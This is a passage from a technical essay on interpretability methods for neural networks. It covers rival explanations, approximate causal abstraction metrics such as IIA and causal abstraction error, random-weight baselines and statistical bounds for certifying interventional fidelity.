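Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that every network that has learned to generalise has a unique ur-explanation, or ideal account of its behaviour. They state this at the end of their "no miracles" argument, without a separate proof. The easiest way to complete the argument is as follows:

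1. It would be a miracle if an explanation correctly predicted the activations at every layer without being close to the truth.
2. So any two explanations that succeed in this way are both close to the truth.
3. Two explanations that are close to the same truth cannot seriously conflict.

The XOR experiments cast doubt on the first step, which assumes that false explanations rarely succeed. If only one in 1,000 candidate explanations is true, and false ones pass a test once in 10,000 tries, then an explanation that passes is about 91% likely to be true. If false ones pass once in ten tries, that falls to about 1%. Four of the 56 formulas for XOR passed, or two if we ignore reversed meanings. At most one of those can be the network's own method, so passing was not rare enough among false explanations to support the assumption.

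Ayonrinde and Jaburi have two good replies. First, the "no miracles" argument is about new predictions, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has almost no chance to make one. Second, they require an explanation to predict the activations themselves, while a logic gate predicts only whether a neuron is on or off. The table of high, middle and low activations predicts more than any of the 24 interpretations, all of which are simplifications of it on ordinary inputs.

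These replies defend the claim that a network has real internal structure for researchers to find, but they don't show that only one explanation of that structure is correct. We can remove conflicts by adding detail, as the table does, but continuing to add it eventually produces a full record of every calculation, which is unique but gives almost no insight. A good explanation has to leave things out, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the best choice of what to leave out depends on what the interpreter already knows and wants to do. So even if the ur-explanation is unique, people who simplify it for different purposes can end up with different explanations.

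### Networks that ordinary data cannot tell apart

Sometimes several explanations remain only because nobody has run the experiment that would distinguish them. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) studied such a case with image classifiers in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*.

Each image showed three handwritten digits: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. Digits from 5 to 9 counted as large and the rest as small. A small pointer selected the left digit, and a large one selected the right. The network had to classify the selected digit as large or small. In the ordinary images, every large digit was red and every small digit was green, so a network could solve the task using either the digits' shapes or their colours.

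Khanzadeh and colleagues gave each network one internal unit per digit, which is on if the network takes that digit to be large. There are four ways in which such a unit could respond to the two kinds of digit that never appear in ordinary images:

| What the unit responds to | Small red digit | Large green digit |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Off | On |
| Colour | Off → on | On → off |
| Large and red together | Off | Off |
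| Either large or red | On | On |

The arrows mark where a colour-detecting unit reverses the response of a shape-detecting unit. Each of the three digits has four possibilities, which gives 64 candidate explanations, and all of them fit ordinary images equally well.

All 50 networks were at least 97.6% accurate on ordinary images, and the ones that had learned to read colour did best, at 100%. But the intended explanation, that the network reads shapes, was wrong about the colour-reading networks for 52% of small interventions, which change one or two things in an image by recolouring a digit or replacing it with one of the other size.

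Collecting more ordinary images would not help, and Khanzadeh and colleagues prove this. Let $R(P,P')$ be the share of interventions about which candidates $P$ and $P'$ disagree. If both fit all the ordinary data, then whatever explanation someone infers from that data, its expected error for at least one of the two is

$$\text{error}\ge\tfrac{1}{2}R(P,P')$$

Wherever the two candidates disagree, any prediction is wrong for at least one of them. If they disagree about 72% of interventions, any explanation must be wrong about at least 36% of interventions for one of the candidates. For these networks, this minimum error was 36% on average, so any method that uses only ordinary images must have at least that much error on some network that fits those images.

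Well-chosen interventions can do much better. The method of Khanzadeh and colleagues picks an intervention for which the remaining candidates predict different outputs, runs it on the network, and discards every candidate that predicted the wrong output. Suppose the pointer is a red 7, which selects a red 9 on the right. If we recolour the 9 green, the output stays the same if its unit responds to shape or to either property, and changes otherwise. This removes half of the 64 candidates. Replacing the 9 with a small red digit halves them again. To learn about the left digit, we also have to change the pointer so that the network selects that digit.

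The search stops when the remaining candidates make the same predictions for every small intervention. It never needed more than six interventions that edited the image. Six is the fewest that can guarantee success, because six yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most $2^6=64$ candidates. In all 53,496 runs where the true explanation was among the candidates, those that remained correctly predicted the network's output for every intervention within the limit.

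The method can fail when the true explanation is not among the candidates. In ten of the networks, the pointer's unit correctly encoded the pointer's size, but the output bypassed that unit through a separate route that depended on the pointer's colour. When the experimenters could also change the internal units, every search that allowed two changes ended with candidates that agreed with one another but were wrong about the network. In all 64 candidates, the output uses the pointer's unit, so the search never tested whether it does. Twenty more random interventions exposed the mistake in 93% of these cases.

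This study had an easier problem than the one with XOR, because the researchers built the networks so that each variable had a known location, and the candidates made different predictions about edited images. The conflicting formulas for XOR agreed on all the inputs and passed every interchange intervention in the test, so no choice among those interventions could have separated them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls this underdetermination, where incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence and only a further assumption or constraint can decide between them.

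### What to do when several explanations remain

One option is to add requirements until only one explanation is left. Simplicity is an obvious requirement, but in experiments by Méloux and colleagues it did not narrow the explanations to one. They also doubt that one extra node is a good enough reason to reject a completely different explanation. Our judgments of what is simple can mislead us too. The network that learned modular addition used waves, and few people would have guessed that this was the simplest method.

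A better requirement, which Méloux and colleagues take from causal abstraction, is that an explanation account for all of the network's states and justify anything it leaves out. For the XOR circuit, this would mean explaining the middle level of activation instead of counting it as on or off. Testing explanations with new kinds of intervention is also a good way to narrow the choice, because it rules out those that make false predictions. Stricter requirements take more work to check, however, and in a large network they may leave no explanation simple enough to use.

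Another option is to accept several explanations and report what they have in common. In all 24 interpretations of the XOR circuit, one first-layer neuron means "not both inputs are 1" and the other means "both inputs are 0", but which neuron has which meaning varies. Khanzadeh and colleagues take a similar approach, since their method guarantees only that the remaining candidates' predictions agree for interventions up to a certain size. In a version of their experiment with continuous colours, infinitely many candidates could remain, but their predictions had to be within a small tolerance of one another.

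This is the most honest way to report a result when nobody can distinguish between the rival explanations. But it requires knowing all the rivals, and nobody can list them all for a large model. The explanations may also have little in common. An analyst who combined Mahale's two most common statements could not say whether the behaviour arises early or late in the model.

The remaining option is to choose an explanation according to its purpose. Someone who wants to steer a model may not care which of two explanations is true if both predict the effects of steering. This resembles constructive empiricism, the view that a scientific theory should predict what we can observe and need not describe hidden reality correctly. Physicists already use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which give the same predictions but, according to Méloux and colleagues, posit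 different underlying entities.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* defends a related position, explanatory pluralism, which holds that understanding a system often takes several models suited to different aims. The paper questions the assumption that a network has one true division into parts. Pluralism works well for explanations at different levels or of different behaviours, but it helps less with the two interpretations of the XOR circuit, which share an aim and contradict each other about which neuron the output uses.

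Judging an explanation by its purpose is also risky when that purpose may change. Whether a network uses shape or colour makes no difference to someone who will only see ordinary images. But if a large green digit later appears, an explanation that had worked until then may give the wrong answer.

Some purposes require a single explanation. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems, and Mahale argues that such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would write something incompatible. Mahale proposes accepting a statement only if a large enough share of reasonable analyses lead to it. The most lenient threshold in the study was 80%, but the most common statement came from 41% of the analyses. Regulators could get analysts to agree by prescribing every setting of the analysis, but they would agree because they had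 followed the same instructions, and the explanation could still be wrong.

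## How much error is allowed, and on which inputs

Exact causal abstraction allows no error. If a high-level model correctly predicts the results of a million interventions on a network and gets one wrong, it is not an exact abstraction of the network. High-level models of trained networks almost never meet this standard, so researchers need to measure how wrong an explanation is and identify the inputs on which it fails. The inputs matter because the same amount of error can be harmless or can invalidate the explanation, depending on which inputs it affects.

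### Approximate abstraction

Geiger and colleagues turn the exact condition into a matter of degree. One still intervenes on the network $L$, converts the result with $\tau$, and compares it with the high-level model $H$ under the matching intervention $\omega(i)$. But three more choices are needed:

1. A similarity measure, $\mathrm{Sim}$, which compares the two results and returns a number.
2. A probability distribution, $P$, over the interventions to try.
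3. A statistic, $\mathbb{S}$, such as the mean, which summarises the numbers.

The degree of approximation is then

$$\mathbb{S}_{i\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)),\,\mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})\big)\Big]$$

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the special case in which $\mathrm{Sim}$ is 1 when the outputs match and 0 when they don't, and $\mathbb{S}$ is the mean. In 2019, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern proposed using the largest error instead, which needs no probability distribution.

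The choice of statistic can matter a lot, as an example from Geiger and colleagues shows. The low-level model adds two whole numbers, and the high-level model adds them after rounding each down to a multiple of ten. For 14 + 28, the true sum is 42, which rounds down to 40, but the high-level model gives 10 + 20 = 30. It is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which is true of 45 of the 100 possible pairs, and is otherwise exact. The mean error is therefore 4.5, the largest is 10, and the median is 0.

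### What an average hides

Suppose two explanations each have an IIA of 90% on networks with 1,000 possible inputs. The first always predicts correctly when the base is one of 900 inputs and always fails for the other 100. The second has a 10% chance of failing on every combination of base and source.

The two explanations have the same IIA, but only the first can be restricted to a large domain where it is exact, namely the 900 good inputs. If the second explanation's failures are independent, the largest set of inputs that can all exchange values without a failure has only about 40 members.

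Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an explanation that passes 70% of interventions is mostly right or completely misleading. They consider it too rigid to look for the largest set of inputs on which an explanation is perfect, as earlier work did, because a single failed intervention disqualifies a set.

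### Combining several causal models

Pîslar and colleagues allow a network to use different methods for different inputs. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ between 1 and 10, then used distributed alignment search to look for intermediate results in each layer.

Each of the three numbers could be found separately up to layer 4, but only their total could be found by layer 11. In between, every explanation with a real intermediate step was partly right. The best partial sum was $X+Y$, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so $Z$ is not yet available when it processes $Y$.

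A combined causal model divides the inputs into groups and assigns a high-level model to each group. For example, the combined model might compute $X+Y$ first when $X$ is at most 3, compute $Y+Z$ first when $X$ is 4, 5 or 6, and add all three at once when $X$ is larger. The intermediate result would then be $2+5=7$ for the inputs 2, 5, 4 and $5+4=9$ for the inputs 5, 5, 4.

The groups come from a greedy search:

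1. For each candidate model, test interchange interventions in both directions between every pair of inputs.
2. Starting with the inputs that do best overall, build the largest group whose average IIA stays above a chosen threshold.
3. Keep the model with the largest group, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.
4. Assign any leftover inputs to a trivial model, which gives the right answer but makes no claim about how the network reaches it.

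The strength of the combined model is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. Increasing strength usually reduces faithfulness. At one extreme, assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect IIA but explains nothing.

For the addition task, combining models explained more inputs at high IIA thresholds than any single model did. A second task had only 64 inputs, all logical formulas such as "not (true and not false)". In two comparisons at a threshold of 100%, no single model explained more than half of the inputs, while the combined models explained 75% and 88%. At a threshold of 80%, every model explained all 64 inputs, so that threshold could not distinguish between the hypotheses.

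These results show that an explanation can be exact on large groups of inputs even when its average score is mediocre. But the thresholds apply only when the base and source belong to the same group, so they don't test swaps between groups. The search also assigns inputs to groups one by one, so unless someone can describe what the inputs in a group have in common, the combined model can't be used to predict which method the network will use on a new input.

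### Splitting the inputs into well and badly explained regions

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, add a step for new inputs. They draw a graph in which each input is a point, and connect two inputs if swaps in both directions give the results the explanation predicts. They search for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible connections are present, then train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to that group.

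Their first test used a version of GPT-2 small that had learned the formula

$$o_5=(o_1\text{ and }o_2)\text{ or }o_3$$

Each of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ indicates whether two particular input symbols are the same. Li and colleagues began with a deliberately crude hypothesis, that a certain place in layer 7 holds the final answer $o_5$. This hypothesis had an IIA of about 78%.

The inputs split into two groups, according to whether $o_1$ and $o_2$ were both true. Swaps within each group usually worked, and swaps between the groups often failed. We would expect this if the place in layer 7 holds only $o_3$. When $o_1$ and $o_2$ are not both true, $o_3$ has the same value as the answer, so it is easy to confuse $o_3$ with the answer.

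If the place holds only $o_3$, the crude hypothesis fails when the source's $o_3$ is false and exactly one of the two inputs has both $o_1$ and $o_2$ true. If each of the three is true half the time, this happens with probability $0.5\times 2\times 0.25\times 0.75$, or about 19%. The expected IIA under this account is therefore 81%, close to the measured 78%.

Li and colleagues then added "$o_1$ and $o_2$" to the hypothesis as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which split that variable into its two parts and produced the complete formula. The procedure also ruled out "($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$)", which gives the same output as the complete formula on every input. The location of the failures therefore provided information that the outputs alone could not.

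The second test used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a language model with about two billion parameters. Each prompt described ten people filling containers, as in "John fills a cup with beer", and then asked who had filled one of them. The hypothesis was that the model records the position of the relevant sentence in the list. Only 24% of prompt pairs passed in both directions. The well-explained group consisted mainly of questions about the first three sentences or the last one. Selecting new prompts by that rule gave an IIA of 90%, and selecting them with a classifier that used the model's internal features gave 98%. This method automatically identified the hypothesis's failure in the middle of the list, which other researchers had already found by hand.

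The third test is less convincing. Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that stores the language people speak in a city. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% within one group of English-speaking cities and within another of Spanish-speaking cities. Every city in such a group has the same language, so swapping the language should not change the answer, and swapping activations that have no influence on the answer would score just as well. A high score within a group is evidence that the activations store a variable only if that variable differs between members of the group.

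Restricting an explanation to the inputs where it works also makes it easier to defend. The restriction is legitimate if someone can identify those inputs in advance, which is why the classifier is useful. But Li and colleagues first discard every input that the network gets wrong, so their explanations don't cover its mistakes, which may be what someone most wants to understand.

### Which interventions are fair

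Pîslar and colleagues point out that the theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify which interventions to test. Researchers usually choose interchange interventions because the replacement values come from a real run, so the high-level model determines what they should mean. But the rest of the network's state comes from a different run, so the combined state may be one that no input produces.

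*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) measured how much this matters in a network that reads handwritten digits. It compared the network with smaller versions that kept only some of the 512 neurons in the second hidden layer. Each test took some of the remaining neurons, replaced their values in both networks with the values they had for another image, and checked whether the two networks gave the same answer. One version kept the 256 neurons whose activations varied most. It agreed with the original 99% of the time when each neuron's value had a 10% chance of being replaced, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

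The choice of similarity measure also mattered for the stronger interventions. In a separate comparison with 50% replacement, counting matching answers gave a score of 67%, while comparing the probabilities the networks assigned to each answer gave 58%. With 20% replacement or less, the difference was too small to detect.

The milder test is arguably fairer. A layer with half its values from a 3 and half from an 8 is probably unlike anything the network has encountered, and an explanation of how the network reads digits need not predict what it does in that state. Training can make some interventions less unusual for a model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fill in hidden words, so hiding a word to measure its effect gives it a familiar kind of input. This helps with removing inputs, but not with arbitrary changes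 to internal values.

But allowing only familiar states can make it impossible to find out which features a network uses. In the experiment with coloured digits, only images unlike the ordinary ones could show whether a network used shape or colour. Unfamiliar states also matter if someone plans to steer a network by changing its activations, or if an attacker might look for unusual inputs.

I think what an explanation claims should determine which interventions are used to test it. If it is meant to cover ordinary runs, a failure in a state that no input can reach is not a good reason to reject it. If it is meant to help someone steer the network, the test should include the states that steering produces. When the purpose is unclear, Asiaee's recommendation to report results for both weak and strong interventions is sensible, because readers can then see how quickly the explanation fails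 as the interventions get stronger.

### Testing the metrics themselves

Because nobody knows the correct explanation of a large trained network, it is hard to tell whether a metric rewards correct explanations. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues therefore tested more than thirty metrics on ten simulated systems with known explanations. One system is a gas of particles, whose high-level explanation is a gas law. Others include a model of predators and prey, a 1970s computer processor and a small transformer compiled from a known program. They also made incorrect explanations for each system by breaking something.

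Metrics that only compared outputs, or checked whether information was present inside the system, could not reliably identify the broken explanations. Metrics based on interventions did best, though their performance varied. In six further experiments with subtle errors, IIA detected the errors in only two. One reason is that IIA checks the final output and can miss mistakes in intermediate variables.

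Only two metrics detected all six errors, both versions of the new causal abstraction error (CAE). CAE changes one or more variables at a time and measures the average disagreement between the two models. It also changes parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. If those parts are irrelevant, as the explanation implies, changing them should have no effect. Without this check, CAE missed two of the six errors.

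The extra check can reject a correct explanation if it changes every omitted neuron. In our four-input network, the three-step explanation is correct but leaves out the neurons $k_1$ to $k_4$, which carry the signal from the first layer to the output. On the input 0, 0, 0, 0, setting $k_1$ to 1 changes the answer from "same relation" to "different relations", so the explanation would fail the check. Méloux and colleagues avoid this by letting the researcher declare some variables internal, which exempts them from the check. But a researcher could misuse the exemption to protect a bad explanation.

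In another experiment, the extra check made correct and incorrect explanations harder to tell apart. Changing the omitted variables sometimes pushed the system into states it could not normally reach, which raised the error of the correct explanation.

About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the broken explanations, but rarer errors took more. In one experiment, a compiled transformer ranked the items in a list, and the false explanation was wrong only when the first item was the smallest. For a list of $\ell$ items, this happens once in $\ell$ cases, and detecting it with 95% reliability took about $2.5\ell$ interventions. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the size of the transformer doesn't affect how many interventions are needed.

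This is good evidence that IIA misses errors that other tests can find, but weaker evidence that the CAE is the best metric for neural networks, because the same team designed the metric and the six errors. Most of the ten main systems had no omitted variables to check. All the systems also have a clean high-level explanation, which a trained network may lack. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a contrived mapping can still get a good CAE score.

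### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. If we test 1,000 regions and accept a 5% risk of a false positive for each, we should expect about 50 false positives.

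*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. Its example is BERT, a language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this better than chance.

Correcting for the number of tests removes the false correlations, but not necessarily the probe's success, which may reflect real information. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with words like "excellent". The probe's success would not show that the network had learned about sentiment.

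The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on networks with the same architecture but random weights. If training had made no difference, the trained network would have a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all of 99 such random networks. *The Dead Salmons* reports that such a comparison eliminated some false discoveries from probing and made other effects much smaller. The comparison is essential for causal abstraction because flexible alignments can get perfect scores on untrained language models.

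Randomising all the weights shows only whether the result depends on training at all. Researchers can randomise a single part of the network to find out whether the result depends on that part, or use a partly trained copy to find out when during training the result appeared.

*The Dead Salmons* calls this comparison a low bar and recommends a broader change, which is to treat explanations as statistical estimates. A poll estimates the views of a population from a sample, so a careful pollster reports a margin of error. A circuit is also an estimate from a sample of prompts, and another sample might have produced a different circuit. On this approach, a researcher has to state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure its errors. The paper then separates four ways in which an estimate can go wrong:

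- The sample is too small, or the result depends on arbitrary settings. More data and proper corrections help with this.
- None of the allowed explanations fits the network well.
- Several incompatible explanations fit equally well, which is the problem of identifiability.
- The researcher measured the wrong thing, for example by showing that information is present and then claiming that the network uses it.

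A margin of error deals only with the first of these. It is still worth having, because many published scores come without one.

### Certified interventional fidelity

Asiaee's method provides such margins for experiments with interventions. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim is about and chooses a score between 0 and 1 for each test. The quantity to estimate is the average score over that whole population. If the researcher fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance and draws them at random, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that, with 95% confidence, the measured average is within

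$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. For 1,000 tests, this is about 4.3 percentage points.

But researchers often check their results as they go and stop when the results look good. Each check is another chance for an unlucky sample to mislead them, so the total risk can be much more than 5%. Asiaee describes two ways to prevent this.

The simpler way is to share out the 5% risk over all possible checks. The check after test $n$ gets a share of

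$$\delta_n=\frac{6}{\pi^2n^2}\times 0.05$$

The first check is allowed about a 3% risk of error, the second about 0.8%, the third about 0.3%, and so on, so the risks never add up to more than 5%, however many checks there are. The chance that any of the intervals is wrong is at most the sum of these risks, so there is at least a 95% chance that all of them are right. The researcher can therefore stop after any check and rely on its interval. This makes the margin wider: after 1,000 tests it is 9.5 percentage points instead of 4.3.

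The second way uses imaginary bets. To test whether the true failure rate could be 10%, we start with one unit of money and bet that failures are rarer than that. Suppose each success multiplies our money by 1.05 and each failure multiplies it by 0.55. If the failure rate is 10%, this is a fair game, since $0.9\times 1.05+0.1\times 0.55=1$. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long we play. So if we reach 20 units, we can reject a failure rate of 10% with 95% confidence, even if we checked after every bet.

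With no failures, 62 successes are enough, because $1.05^{62}$ is just over 20. Asiaee's program adjusts its bets as it goes and starts with a bet of zero, so it needs at least 64 successes in the reported experiments. The smaller digit network with 99% agreement needed only this minimum of 64 tests to certify agreement of at least 90%, compared with 1,141 for the simpler method. When half the neurons' values were replaced, none of the smaller networks could be certified at that level.

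Asiaee also applied the method to the circuit that identifies indirect objects in GPT-2 small. Restoring the normal activations of 13 attention heads recovered an average of 97% of the model's usual preference for the right name. Certifying a recovery of at least 90% took 102 prompts, and certifying at least 95% took 357.

The method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. They give less weight to the kinds they oversample, so the estimate still applies to the original population. In Asiaee's comparison, however, this was no faster than random sampling, which typically needed 88 tests to show that agreement was below 70%. The two targeted methods typically needed 118 and 201.

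### No failures in 1,000 interventions

Suppose we decide in advance to run 1,000 random interventions, and the explanation predicts all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance of this result is $(1-q)^{1000}$. We can rule out any $q$ that makes this chance less than 5%, which gives

$$q\le 1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.003$$

The failure rate is therefore at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If we want to be free to stop early, we have to accept a higher limit:

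| Method | Limit on the failure rate after 1,000 successes |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation, number of tests fixed in advance | 0.3% |
| Betting, valid at any stopping point | About 0.6% |
| Sharing out the risk, valid at any stopping point | 9.5% |

The limit also rises if we test many explanations and report the best one. To correct for testing 100 explanations, we can divide the 5% risk equally among them. No errors on 1,000 interventions then gives a limit of about 0.76% instead of 0.3%.

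Even a limit of 0.3% allows 3,000 failures in a million cases, and it applies only to the distribution we sampled from. The three-step explanation of our small network would pass all 1,000 tests on inputs of 0 and 1, but it would fail some if the inputs could also be 1000.

A small change in the distribution can also introduce failures that sampling is unlikely to find. The explanation of the small network is exact when the inputs are whole numbers up to 199. If we also allow 200, the explanation fails only when one pair differs by 200 and the other by 1. Random inputs meet this condition about once in a million tests, so 1,000 tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Someone who has read the weights can immediately construct one, such as 200, 0, 1, 0. To claim that no such input exists, we need a proof that covers the worst case.
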